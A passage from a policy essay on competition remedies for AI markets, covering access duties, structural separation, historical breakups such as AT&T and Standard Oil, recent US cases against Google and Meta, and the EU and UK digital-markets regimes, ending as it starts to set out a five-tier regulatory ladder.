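The best evidence on compulsory sharing comes from the American telephone company AT&T and its Bell System. The US government sued in 1949, arguing that Bell was shutting other manufacturers out of the market for telephone equipment. Under the 1956 settlement, Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents from the same year and field. Citations of Bell's patents rose by about 17% relative to the others, mainly because of young and small companies.

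The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still controlled the telephone network and bought equipment from its own manufacturer, so a rival with free patents had almost nobody to sell to. Newcomers could find customers in other industries, which the settlement also barred Bell from entering. By the same logic, search data will help a rival assistant only if people can easily choose that assistant on their phones, so Europe's combination of orders on data and Android access is more promising than either order alone.

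Evidence from broadband is more mixed. Under local-loop unbundling, a telephone company has to rent the copper line into each home to competitors, which install their own equipment at the local exchange. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) compared around 5,600 exchange areas in Britain as competitors arrived between 2005 and 2009. Entry increased the number of broadband subscribers only in the early years, but it continued to improve speeds. Britain had required unbundling since 2001, but this had little effect until the regulator cut the rental price and made BT, the former monopoly, run its network as a separate division.

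In the United States, regulators instead removed such duties. They stopped requiring telephone companies to share the broadband part of their lines in 2003, and lifted further duties in 2005. *Natural Experiments in U.S. Broadband Regulation* (Hazlett and Caliskan, 2008) compares telephone companies' broadband with cable broadband, which never had these duties. By the end of 2006, telephone companies' broadband had about 65% more subscribers than its earlier trend predicted. That number probably overstates the effect, because early trends are a poor guide in a fast-growing market. It also doesn't show whether subscribers had a better choice of provider.

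The newest duties have shown only early signs of an effect. The European Commission reports that developers who requested access to phone operating systems have made apps that can sound an alarm even when the phone is switched off. These apps are useful, but they are a much smaller result than a rival assistant that takes users from Gemini.

### Investment

Companies may build less if they have to share what they build. In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) studied more than 70 telephone companies in 20 countries over ten years and found that access regulation reduced investment by both the established companies and their competitors. The concern is greater in AI than it was for copper lines, because most of those lines were already in the ground, whereas AI companies have yet to build most of the computing capacity they will need in a few years.

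How much an access duty discourages investment depends on what the company must share. Google collects click data as a by-product of running a search engine, and would keep doing so if it had to share the data. The European order also doesn't require Google to share its algorithms. A duty to rent out chips or a frontier model at a regulated price is riskier, because companies build them for the expected profit. For chips and models, it would be safer to require equal treatment without regulating the general price level, at least while several providers compete.

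Besanson argues that regulators should tolerate a small service gap rather than require fully equal treatment, because some of a company's reward for building capacity comes from using it in its own products. He suggests a tolerance of 0.10 to 0.15, but does not derive this range from his model.

### Privacy and security

Google's privacy objection has some merit, since people type secrets into search engines. The European Commission requires Google to remove account names and exact times, delete queries that contain rare terms, and ensure that every user shares a location, device type and language with a group of at least 1,000. These steps can't eliminate the risk, so recipients must also keep the data separate, never try to identify anyone, and pass an audit every year. Stricter anonymisation would make the data less useful, as Google's original offer showed.

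Android access carries a different risk, because a malicious or badly made assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could do serious harm. According to the European Commission, Google may therefore limit five of the 11 features to services that meet published privacy and security standards. Google certifies these services together with independent third parties, and each assessment must be completed within four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, a legal commentary, criticizes the decision for handing some control back to Google. Leaving certification entirely to independent bodies would address that criticism and still keep dangerous assistants out.

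### Setting and policing the terms

Access duties require a regulator to monitor companies continuously. Narechania and Sitaraman concede that this may make the duties second best to separating a company's businesses. An official can easily see whether a cloud company owns a model developer, but it is much harder to find out whether the company gives that developer slightly better service. Customers may also be afraid to complain about a supplier they depend on.

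Google's record in Europe supports access duties. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The Commission had opened that investigation 28 months earlier. The other €430 million of the total was for restricting how app developers told customers about cheaper offers.

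Model interfaces should be easier to check than search rankings, because an auditor can test them automatically. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a provider's own app and its API at the same time of day, repeatedly over months. The comparison will never be perfect, since the app may add its own instructions or tools. It can also be hard to tell why a model seems worse. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, some developers thought its predecessor had become worse and suspected that Anthropic had moved computing elsewhere. Anthropic denied doing so deliberately. A capacity shortage or a change in what people were asking could have looked the same from outside. Settling the matter would have required repeated tests of both channels and data on capacity.

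Price and eligibility take longer to settle than technical tests. Google's duty to share search data began in March 2024, and the first usable data is due 34 months later. Much of that time was spent arguing about what the duty meant. For AI, a regulator could write standard terms for each layer before any company meets the trigger. These would cover who qualifies, how to calculate the price and which tests to run. Talks would then start from a complete contract instead of the company's first offer.

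## The case for separation and breakup

Even with good standard terms, regulators would have to keep policing a company that still profits from favouring its own business. Supporters of separation want to remove that motive by changing ownership. A cloud company with no stake in any model developer gains little by serving one developer worse than another. Similarly, in Besanson's model, a provider with no app of its own gains nothing from sabotage.

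The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* describes structural separation as breaking up big companies so that they can't own several stages of a supply chain. The institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, suggests that a government could keep cloud companies out of the market for foundation models, make the largest technology companies give up their cloud businesses, or stop chip designers from investing in AI developers.

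Supporters also worry about political power, because a company that obeys every access duty can still spend money on lobbying to weaken those duties. The AI Now Institute's *Tackle Corporate Concentration Across the Entire AI Stack* argues that technology companies use mergers and circular spending deals to consolidate their power. In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer, which spends the money on the supplier's products.

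Separation has a long history in the United States. A 1906 law, for example, barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that also mined coal could leave rival mines without wagons. Lina Khan, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued in 2019 for reviving this approach.

Most supporters want governments to act early. The Open Markets Institute's *AI and Market Concentration* recommends divestitures and stricter merger control, and co-author Max von Thun rejects a "wait and see" approach. Businesses under one owner gradually come to share staff, software and customers, which makes them harder to separate later.

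### Sales, separations and bans on buying

A divestiture makes a company sell a business it owns, or hand it to its shareholders as an independent company. Line-of-business separation is a standing rule about which businesses one company may combine, so it also binds companies that have not yet tried to combine them. A bar on acquisitions leaves a company intact but stops it from buying others.

The bar on acquisitions is the least disruptive of these measures, since no existing business has to be broken up. It would have to cover deals in which a company hires most of a start-up's staff and licenses its technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024. Like a review of deals, it does nothing about a company that grows by building its own businesses. A divestiture shrinks the company at once, but without a line-of-business rule the company could build the same business again.

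### Earlier breakups

| Case | Trigger | Executor | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | Illegal monopolisation | Federal courts | 1906–1911 | 34 separate companies |
| US utility holding companies | Owning more than one connected utility system, or too many layers of companies | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 1935 to the 1950s | 216 registered holding companies in 1938, 18 in 1958 |
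| Large Japanese companies | Size that restricted competition | A Japanese commission under the US occupation | 1947–1949 | 325 companies designated, 11 split |
| AT&T | Alleged illegal monopolisation | Justice Department and a federal court, by settlement | 1974–1984 | Local telephone service separated from the rest |
| Microsoft | Illegal monopolisation | Federal court, reversed on appeal | 1998–2001 | No breakup |

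Courts acted in response to an offence, proved or alleged. In the two cases where size or structure was enough, a legislature had passed a special law in extraordinary circumstances, one during the Great Depression and the other during a military occupation.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 is the best precedent for the top tier of a response ladder. By the early 1930s, a few holding companies controlled most of the American electricity industry through layers of subsidiaries. The FTC had been investigating them since 1928, so Congress had years of evidence. Under the Act, anyone with 10% of a utility's voting shares counted as a holding company unless they persuaded the SEC otherwise. Each holding company had to shrink to a single connected system, with narrow exceptions, but could propose its own plan for doing so. The companies fought the law until the Supreme Court upheld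 its main provisions in 1946. The Act did break up the holding companies, but the process took about two decades.

Japan's law of 1947 had much less effect. The commission designated 325 companies in February 1948, but by then officials in Washington wanted Japan to be an economically strong ally in the Cold War. An American board reviewed the list, and the commission split only 11 companies. Some of the pieces later merged again, including the two halves of Japan's largest steelmaker in 1970.

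National security concerns nearly stopped the AT&T breakup too. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) reports that the Defense Department and the Reagan administration kept pressing William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, to settle it. If the US government wanted to break up a leading AI company, its defence officials would probably raise the same objection, this time about China.

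In June 2000, a judge ordered Microsoft to separate its Windows operating system from its other software. A year later, the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly but overturned the breakup order, partly because the judge had not held a hearing on the remedy. The court also wanted clearer evidence that the illegal conduct had created or preserved the monopoly. The Justice Department dropped its request for a breakup that September. The evidence requirement still makes it hard to win a breakup in the United States, because a company may have become dominant mostly by lawful means.

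The breakup of Standard Oil shows that separate companies don't always compete. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in all the successors, so the same people controlled them at first, and for years many of the companies kept to their own regions. This matters for AI because founders control some of the largest companies through special voting shares. If Meta handed its AI business to its shareholders on the same voting terms, Mark Zuckerberg would control both companies. An effective breakup order would have to forbid common control.

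### Innovation after the AT&T breakup

Before the breakup, AT&T's Bell System provided more than 85% of local and long-distance telephone service in the United States and made 82% of the telephone equipment. Its 1974 revenue was larger relative to the American economy than Apple's was in 2020. Rivals in equipment and long-distance service needed its local networks to reach customers and complained that Bell refused to connect them.

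The settlement combined three remedies. It split off the local networks as seven independent regional companies, required them to give every long-distance provider equal access, and barred them from manufacturing equipment.

Watzinger and Schnitzer compared American inventors' patenting in technologies where Bell had been active with their patenting in similar technologies where it had not. If something other than the breakup had raised patenting everywhere, it should have risen in both groups. Between 1982 and 1990, patents in Bell's technologies rose by 19% relative to the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. That is 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all patents granted to American inventors.

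Bell's own patents fell by about 107 a year, or 24%, but the number of its most important patents did not fall. This is probably the study's most useful finding for AI, because many people had feared that the breakup would ruin Bell Laboratories, where researchers had invented the transistor. Inventors also explored more kinds of telecommunications technology, and the number of narrow patent categories in use rose by 8.9% relative to the comparison group.

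The breakup probably worked by giving rivals access to customers, which they had still lacked after the 1956 settlement. The Bell companies bought 92% of their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer in 1982, but only 58% in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987.

The study is good evidence that separating a bottleneck from competitive businesses can help innovation, but weaker evidence that ownership matters more than conduct. The equal-access duty began at the same time as the separation, so their effects can't be measured separately. Patents are also a rough measure of innovation, since they record inventions whether or not anyone finds them useful. Watzinger and Schnitzer found that research spending rose too, which suggests that companies did more than change their patent strategies.

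The researchers also studied Standard Oil, which had used its control of oil transport against rival refiners. After the company's breakup in 1911, patents in oil technologies rose by 14.9% relative to similar technologies. That is reassuring, but two cases are very few. Writing in ProMarket in 2023, the researchers caution that a breakup can be enormously costly and makes sense only if no cheaper measure would bring the same benefits.

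### Two plans for breakup by numbers

American reformers have twice tried to make measured concentration, rather than an offence, the trigger for breakup. In late 1967 President Lyndon Johnson secretly asked a group led by Phil Neal, dean of the University of Chicago Law School, to recommend changes to antitrust law. The group's report proposed a Concentrated Industries Act. In 1973 Senator Philip Hart introduced his Industrial Reorganization Act.

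| | Neal's proposal | Hart's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration test | Four or fewer companies hold at least 70% of a market in at least seven of ten years | Four or fewer companies make at least 50% of sales in any one of the last three years |
| Other tests | Market sales of at least $500 million a year, and a company share above 15% | None needed; either of two other tests was also enough: a return above 15% on net worth for five years running, or three years without substantial price competition |
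| Consequence | Divestiture until no company has more than 12% | Presumed monopoly power, which the company must give up |
| Exemptions | Substantial loss of economies of scale | The same, or power that comes only from valid patents |
| Executor | Attorney General and courts | A new commission and a special court |

Applying Neal's 12% limit to the AI market would turn three developers into eight. Menlo Ventures estimated that in mid-2025 Anthropic had 32% of business use of language models, OpenAI 25% and Google 20%, for a total of 77%. To get every piece below 12%, the court would have to divide Anthropic and OpenAI into three companies each and Google's model business into two.

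The seven-year requirement would have delayed all this, however. OpenAI began selling access to a large language model in 2020, so the market is only now old enough to qualify. Waiting seven years may have been reasonable for steel or cars, but it is far too slow for AI. Hart's single-year test is too easy to meet, since cloud computing, AI chips and language models would all qualify.

The exemption for economies of scale would probably decide most AI cases. A developer could argue that it would train a worse model with a third of its computing power, and it would often be right. The exemption would do much less to protect a company that combines a cloud business with a model developer, because after a separation the cloud business would keep its data centres and the developer could rent computing power from it.

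Neither plan became law. Hovenkamp (2009), in *Introduction to The Neal Report and the Crisis in Antitrust*, gives both political and economic reasons. Johnson did not run again, and President Nixon appointed a competing group that rejected most of Neal's warnings about concentration. The economics behind the report was also losing credibility. Neal's group relied on a theory that a market's structure determines how companies behave, and on studies showing that concentrated industries earned higher profits. Critics replied that an efficient company might both grow large and earn more, so high profits did not prove that concentration was harmful.

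Hart's bill ran into the same criticism. Manne opposed it in *Testimony on the Proposed Industrial Reorganization Act of 1973*, and businesses opposed it too. The Senate held hearings for several years but never voted on the bill, and Hart died in 1976.

William Baxter, who had been a member of Neal's group, later turned against most of its report but still insisted on breaking up AT&T. He believed that regulation of the company's local service gave it an incentive to monopolise other markets. His position suggests that one can argue for separation without accepting the theory behind Neal's thresholds. But that argument requires somebody to identify the bottleneck, which can't be done from market share alone.

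Neal's group also proposed a milder rule that would be easier to apply to AI. It would have banned any merger involving a company with more than 10% of the market in large industries where four companies held more than half. Hovenkamp points out that this would have covered some markets that the 2009 merger guidelines treated as unconcentrated. That criticism is weak for cloud computing, where three companies have two-thirds of the market.

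### The recent American cases

US agencies have failed in all three recent attempts to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. They have yet to take their monopolisation cases against Amazon and Apple to trial.

The first failure was the Google search case, in which Judge Mehta declined to order the sale of Chrome. He reasoned that Google had not used the browser to carry out the illegal restraints, which were contracts that made its search engine the default on phones and browsers. He also thought AI chatbots had begun to challenge Google.

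Google wants the appeals court to overturn the monopoly finding itself (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The enforcers want Google to stop sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026 (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

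In the second case, the FTC wanted Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. The agency had allowed both purchases and sued only in 2020. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, because TikTok and YouTube now competed for the same users. Meta says in its appeal brief that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's news feed and 5% of Instagram's (MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026)). In October 2026 the FTC was still asking the appeals court to reinstate the case (MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026)).

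The ruling in FTC v. Meta is a strong argument for stopping acquisitions early, because by the time of the judgment the FTC had to prove a monopoly in a market that had changed greatly since Meta bought Instagram and WhatsApp. The ruling also supports critics of breakup, who can say that competition arrived without one.

The third case concerned the software that places advertisements on websites. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google held illegal monopolies through AdX, its advertising exchange, and DFP, the tool publishers use to sell advertising space, and had unlawfully tied the two together. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google give up both, but she refused on 2 September 2026.

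*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) describes why Brinkema decided against a breakup. She thought it would be too complex, and that requiring Google to share data and work with rivals would achieve the same result. She noted that nobody had committed to buying AdX, and thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising, much as Mehta had expected it to disrupt search. Montoya replies that potential buyers could not commit before examining the business, and that Google had repeatedly replaced abandoned policies with new ones that served the same purpose.

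A company can be broken up without a buyer. When Standard Oil and AT&T were broken up, their shareholders received shares in the new companies. A ladder could make distributing shares the default and use a sale only where common ownership would be a problem.

Google must now connect AdX and DFP to competing products and stop its AdWords buying tool from favouring its own exchange. The order lasts six years, not the 15 the government requested. The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief and stressed that the court had accepted ending the monopolies as a proper aim. In *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, Macpherson (2026), policy director at the consumer group Public Knowledge, expects Google's control of the market to continue. Constantin (2026) reports in *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* that the European Commission has examined the same conduct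 and says only a sale of part of Google's services would fix it.

Google is appealing, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. In September the Justice Department left open the possibility of also appealing, to challenge the refusal to order a breakup (Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*). The case had already taken more than three and a half years from lawsuit to remedy.

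All three cases show how reluctant judges are to break up a working company when a milder remedy is available. Each case began with alleged offences, however, so none tested a breakup based on power alone.

### What could be divided in an AI company

The clearest place to split a company is between cloud computing and model development. OpenAI and Anthropic are leading developers that don't own a cloud company. Google could in principle separate the team that makes Gemini from its data centres and chips. The new developer would need a long computing contract from its first day, with guarantees of equal treatment, so even a full separation would start with an access duty. Google would also lose some efficiency, because its chip designers and model researchers now plan together.

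Stakes in other companies are even easier to separate. Amazon and Google could sell their shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft its shares in OpenAI, without moving any employees or chips. But Anthropic and OpenAI might then struggle to raise as much money, and their computing contracts would preserve much of their dependence on these companies.

Separating models from the products built on them is harder. ChatGPT's subscribers pay for OpenAI's research, and their conversations help improve its models. The boundary also keeps moving, since a model that can search the web and book a hotel already does much of what a separate app used to do. AT&T's case suggests that policing this boundary would take a lot of work. Judge Harold Greene, who oversaw the settlement, spent 12 years ruling on what the separated companies could do, until Congress replaced the settlement with a new law.

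A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can be copied for almost nothing, so a court that divided a developer in two could give each successor the complete model. Earlier breakups lacked this advantage. AT&T, for example, could not have given two companies the same telephone network. The copies would soon go out of date, though, and each company would need enough chips to run its own. Storing the weights at two companies would also give thieves a second place to steal them from.

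A breakup can assign data centres to different owners site by site. This works well for computing that answers users' questions, but less well for training, which needs many chips working closely together. If 100,000 chips can train a model in 90 days, half of them would need at least 180. The largest training runs currently double in size every six months, so a developer with half as much computing would be about six months behind in the size of its training runs, and one with a quarter would be about a year behind.

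Research teams may be the hardest part of an AI company to divide. Much of what they know is not written down, and a court can't make researchers stay at the company it assigns them to. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. After a breakup, researchers could reunite at one of the successor companies or at a rival.

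Separating cloud companies from model developers looks practical, but dividing a single developer would destroy much of its value. Separation would stop a cloud company from favouring its own models. However, a developer that pulled far ahead through automated research would still be one company with one set of leaders, and five companies would still own most of the world's AI computing.

### Whether more rivals would race harder

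A common objection to breakup is that developers would take more risks to stay ahead if they had more competitors. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI, where each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. In their model, adding teams can increase the danger of disaster, especially if taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. A breakup could also erase the head start that a leading developer might have used to test its models more carefully.

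This objection is weak against separating cloud businesses from model developers, because the number of developers stays the same. Separation could even slow the race a little if developers could no longer draw on a parent company's profits. But an independent developer might feel more pressure to release products and earn money quickly.

The objection is much stronger against dividing a frontier developer. Supporters can reply that several companies are already racing, so one more may change little, and that each successor would have less computing power. They can add that a company with a long lead might use it to entrench itself instead of developing AI more carefully. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the answer may depend on who runs the company.

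Governments could reduce the danger by holding every developer to the same safety requirements, including tests before release. Those rules would be worth having without a breakup but would matter more after one, because each successor would start with a powerful model and a strong reason to hurry. A government that can't yet enforce such rules should probably not divide a frontier developer.

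## The case for judging each firm on its facts

Critics of preset tiers think that numerical thresholds and categories will often cover the wrong companies or impose the wrong duties, whether the remedy is a breakup or something milder. They want an authority to examine each company's market and behaviour before imposing anything, which would make every tier discretionary.

AI markets change quickly, which is a good argument for judging each firm on its facts. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% in mid-2025. A ladder that put access duties on OpenAI in 2023 would have burdened a company that was about to lose its lead. The judge in the Meta case similarly found that TikTok and YouTube had become competitors by the time he ruled.

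Size can also reflect merit. A firm may hold a large market share because customers prefer its models or because they can't afford to leave, and only an investigation can show which. The argument from speed is weaker for cloud computing, though, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google have led for years.

### What a wrong decision costs

Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, gave this view its best-known theory. Judges have imperfect information, so they will sometimes punish useful behaviour and sometimes excuse harmful behaviour. Truth on the Market's *‘The Limits of Antitrust’ by Frank Easterbrook* quotes his conclusion that the law should minimise the sum of three costs:

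total cost = harmful practices that escape + useful practices that the law condemns or deters + the cost of the system itself

Easterbrook thought it was usually better to err on the side of excusing a company. He reasoned that monopoly profits attract competitors, who eventually wear the monopoly down, whereas a court's mistake lasts because later courts follow it. In *The Easterbrook Theorem*, Wright and Mungan (2021) apply this argument to Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. They wrote amid proposals to reverse the burden of proof in such cases, as a presumptive tier does.

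The result depends heavily on how long each mistake lasts. Suppose a dominant company costs its customers €2 billion a year, while an unnecessary duty costs the public €1 billion a year in products that companies delay or never build. Suppose also that both mistakes are equally likely. If a rival would displace the company in two years and the unnecessary duty would last ten, failing to act costs €4 billion and the duty costs €10 billion, so waiting is safer. But if the company would stay dominant for 15 years and officials would remove a mistaken duty after three, failing to act costs €30 billion and the duty costs €3 billion, so acting is safer.

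The standard reply to Easterbrook is that he assumed markets correct themselves. *Taking the error out of 'error cost' analysis* argues that conservative critics of antitrust overstate how common and serious wrongful intervention is, and understate both for wrongful inaction. Search is a difficult case for Easterbrook because Google has had over 90% of traditional search in the UK for at least 15 years, according to *Google's general search services* (2026), a consultation by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA).

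A successful newcomer may not solve the problem either. Göhsl (2026), in *What if disruption really happens*, points out that a new product often creates its own market, which the newcomer then controls while the incumbent keeps the old one. ChatGPT could come to control a new market in this way while Google keeps search. Göhsl would apply the lighter duties in Article 17 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) to such newcomers.

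With AI, a mistake might also never correct itself, because no rival could later weaken a company that had become entrenched in Stead and Hobbs's sense. Easterbrook's three costs are still the right ones to compare, but his preference for waiting no longer follows from them.

### Categories that may not fit AI

In June 2026 the trade association CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, published a study it had commissioned from Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam. CCIA's announcement, Peters (2026), in *Applying the DMA to Generative AI Would Create a Dangerous ‘Taxonomy Trap’*, describes three mismatches between the DMA and generative AI:

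- The Act assumes that data stays within one service, but AI developers use data across training, fine-tuning, answering and memory.
- It assumes fixed points of access, but an AI agent decides what to connect to as it works.
- Its rules against self-preferencing are about ranking existing items, but a chatbot writes something new.

Schrepel also objects that companies competing in the same AI market would have different duties. A developer with a lot of market power but no designated service would have no duties. He sees no sign yet of the mature lock-in that the Act was meant to address, and concludes that authorities should use ordinary competition law, case by case.

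This conclusion suits CCIA's members, several of which are gatekeepers. Under ordinary competition law they could continue their practices while each case ran, and the Google shopping case took almost 14 years from start to final judgment. However, the funding probably doesn't explain Schrepel's view, because *Questioning the Digital Markets Act's Legality* (Schrepel and de Boiscuillé, 2026) had challenged the Act four months earlier without outside funding.

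His point about agents seems the strongest, because a duty to open an access point achieves little if the access point changes with every task. The point about unequal duties is true, but it supports extending the Act to more AI companies as much as it supports leaving them all out.

ICLE, a think tank often critical of competition regulation, argues that listing generative AI as a category is premature because nobody knows what the main kinds of AI service will be. Developers might avoid trying new designs if the rules were written for today's chatbots.

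Some academics agree on the problem but want the opposite remedy. Göhsl (2025), in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI*, doubts that the DMA applies to AI agents, given their different business models, and wants legislators to rewrite it. The European Commission has proposed repealing an older regulation from which the DMA takes some of its definitions, including that of a search engine. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, argues that the repeal would force legislators to reopen the DMA anyway, and that they should use the chance to adapt it to AI.

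Amazon's objections to the Commission's preliminary findings on its cloud business concerned cost and competition. A spokesperson quoted by ITPro said the findings disregarded the range of cloud services available to Europeans, and that the EU's Data Act already regulates the sector. Amazon has an obvious interest in avoiding new duties, but the Data Act does overlap with them, since it bans charges for switching cloud provider from January 2027. Still, Amazon's complaint is a poor argument for judging each company on its facts, because the Commission did that in the cloud cases.

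### Products that reached Europe late

Critics can also point to products that companies delayed in the EU. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 and in the EU that December. Apple brought its first Apple Intelligence features to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and blamed the DMA for the delay. Euronews' *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (2026) describes how Apple's delay of its new AI features for Siri turned the DMA into a consumer issue.

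The Act can plausibly cause such delays. If Google must give rival assistants each new Android function as soon as its own assistant gets it, Google has to finish the version for rivals before it can launch. But the companies choose their own release dates, and they benefit when customers blame the law. Privacy rules and translation can cause delays too. A fair test would compare these products with the same companies' products that the DMA doesn't affect.

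### The British ladder

Britain's *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024* relies on judgement at almost every step. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can't designate a company unless its turnover exceeds £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK, but a company above either threshold has no duties until the CMA investigates it.

In the investigation, the CMA decides whether the company has "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity. It must find substantial and entrenched market power, looking at least five years ahead, and a position of strategic significance. That position can come from the company's size or from many other businesses relying on it, which is close to the kind of dependence that worries Marciniak. Almost any service or content supplied over the internet counts as a digital activity, so the CMA could investigate a chatbot without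 waiting for a new category. Nvidia's chip sales probably fall outside the Act.

The CMA has nine months to decide whether to designate a company. If it misses the deadline without an extension, the law treats that as a decision not to designate. Delay therefore favours the company, whereas under the DMA a company above the thresholds has to argue that it should not be designated.

A designation lasts five years. It requires the company to report certain acquisitions worth £25 million or more before completing them, but does not by itself impose rules on conduct. The CMA can then write conduct requirements for that company alone. Each one must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and the CMA must consult the public first. It must also show that the requirement is proportionate, meaning that it will work, is no more burdensome than necessary and does not cause disproportionate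 harm. The CMA can change or remove a requirement at any time.

The Act also has a method for settling disputes over price, which have weakened access duties elsewhere. If a company breaks an order about fair payment terms, the CMA can, as a last resort, ask both sides for a final offer and impose one of the two. Each side has a reason to make a moderate offer, because an extreme one is likely to lose.

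Pro-competition interventions are the top tier. If the CMA finds that a feature of the activity harms competition, it can order remedies, including the sale of a business. It has nine months to investigate and normally four more to make the order, and it can test a measure on some users first. The company need not have broken any rule, whereas a breakup under the DMA requires three non-compliance decisions. In principle, the CMA could go from opening its first investigation to ordering a divestiture in 22 months. It does not appear to have used this power yet.

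### The record so far

The CMA opened its first investigation, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025 and designated Google on 10 October. It recognised AI assistants as an emerging threat to Google but found their future too uncertain to change its conclusion that Google's position would probably last at least five years. The designation covers the AI features in Google's search results but not its Gemini assistant.

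On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed its first conduct requirement. Publishers can now stop Google from using their content in AI search features, such as its AI Overviews summaries, or to fine-tune AI models. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results. It has nine months to make all the changes. Two more requirements followed on 17 June. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI features. This partly answers Schrepel's point about ranking, since producing even a newly written summary involves selecting and ordering sources. The other requirement gives legal force to an existing tool that lets people take their data elsewhere.

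The CMA also plans to make Google offer a choice of search services on Android phones and in the Chrome browser. It revised the plan in September so that assistants such as ChatGPT could be among the options, and it expects to decide by the end of the year (CMA, 2026). The revision came eight months after the first proposal, much faster than legislators could add a new type of service to the DMA.

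KGI (2026), a research institute at Georgetown University, criticised the original proposals for doing little to give rival search engines data or distribution. The criticism about data still applies, because the British requirement helps people move their own search history, while the European order gives rivals data from millions of searches. The CMA also put off deciding whether publishers need fair payment terms. In January 2026 it planned to wait 12 months to see what the first measures achieved (CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026)), but it now says it may act sooner.

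Progress on phones has been slower. The CMA designated Apple's and Google's mobile platforms on 22 October 2025. In February 2026 both companies offered commitments on how they review and rank apps, and the CMA accepted them. Ashfords' *Apple and Google commit to app store reforms*, a law firm's summary, notes that the CMA can't directly enforce these commitments. The CMA's *Apple's mobile platform* page shows that the regulator proposed a rule on outside payments in June and one on contactless technology in October, but had imposed neither by 2 December.

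The CMA has faced the usual objections even though it tailors its rules to each firm. *UK CMA Proposals for External Payments and NFC* (Tsai, 2026) quotes press reports that Apple called the payments proposal "highly intrusive" and a form of price regulation. It also quotes the CMA's finding that no company has launched a rival to Apple's digital wallet in the UK, unlike in the EU. However, some of Apple's own products may take longer to reach the EU.

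| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Time to designation | About four months after meeting the thresholds | Nine months after an investigation opens |
| Time to first duties | About ten months after meeting the thresholds | Almost 17 months after the investigation opened for Google search; none yet for mobile platforms |
| Companies designated | Seven, for 23 services (April 2026) | Two, for three activities; Microsoft proposed |
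| AI features covered | Those in designated services, including search and Android | Those in Google search |
| Cloud computing | Preliminary view that AWS and Azure should be gatekeepers | No designation investigation |

The EU's speed advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because the first usable data comes 34 months after Google's duty to share search data began. The British publisher requirement should be fully in place about 26 months after the CMA opened its investigation. The two duties are too different for a precise comparison, but judging each company on its facts need not take longer to produce a rule that works. It is still slow for AI, where computing capacity can double during one investigation.

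The CMA's choice of cases is a bigger weakness. On 31 March 2026 it announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software but declined to open designation investigations into Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services, although its own inquiry had recommended them the previous July. Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* calls this a surprise and says it is likely to raise questions about whether the CMA is under-using its powers. Amazon and Microsoft had promised voluntary changes, and the CMA said in October that more could be done (CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026)).

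When the CMA chooses cases, it considers the likely benefits, its own resources and the government's strategic priorities. A very powerful company can therefore go uninvestigated for reasons unrelated to its power. A threshold could help without deciding the outcome, by requiring the CMA either to investigate any company above it or to publish its reasons for not doing so.

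## A five-tier ladder written out with numbers

One ladder can combine all of these views. Disclosure and audits impose a small enough burden to apply automatically, access duties can rest on a presumption, as in the Digital Markets Act, and a breakup can wait until a court has examined the facts. The ladder below is an illustration that no government has proposed, and its levels are debatable.

It measures each company by its share of four world totals:

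- Computing: AI computing capacity that the company owns or uses, whichever is higher.
- Model revenue: sales of AI models and access to them.
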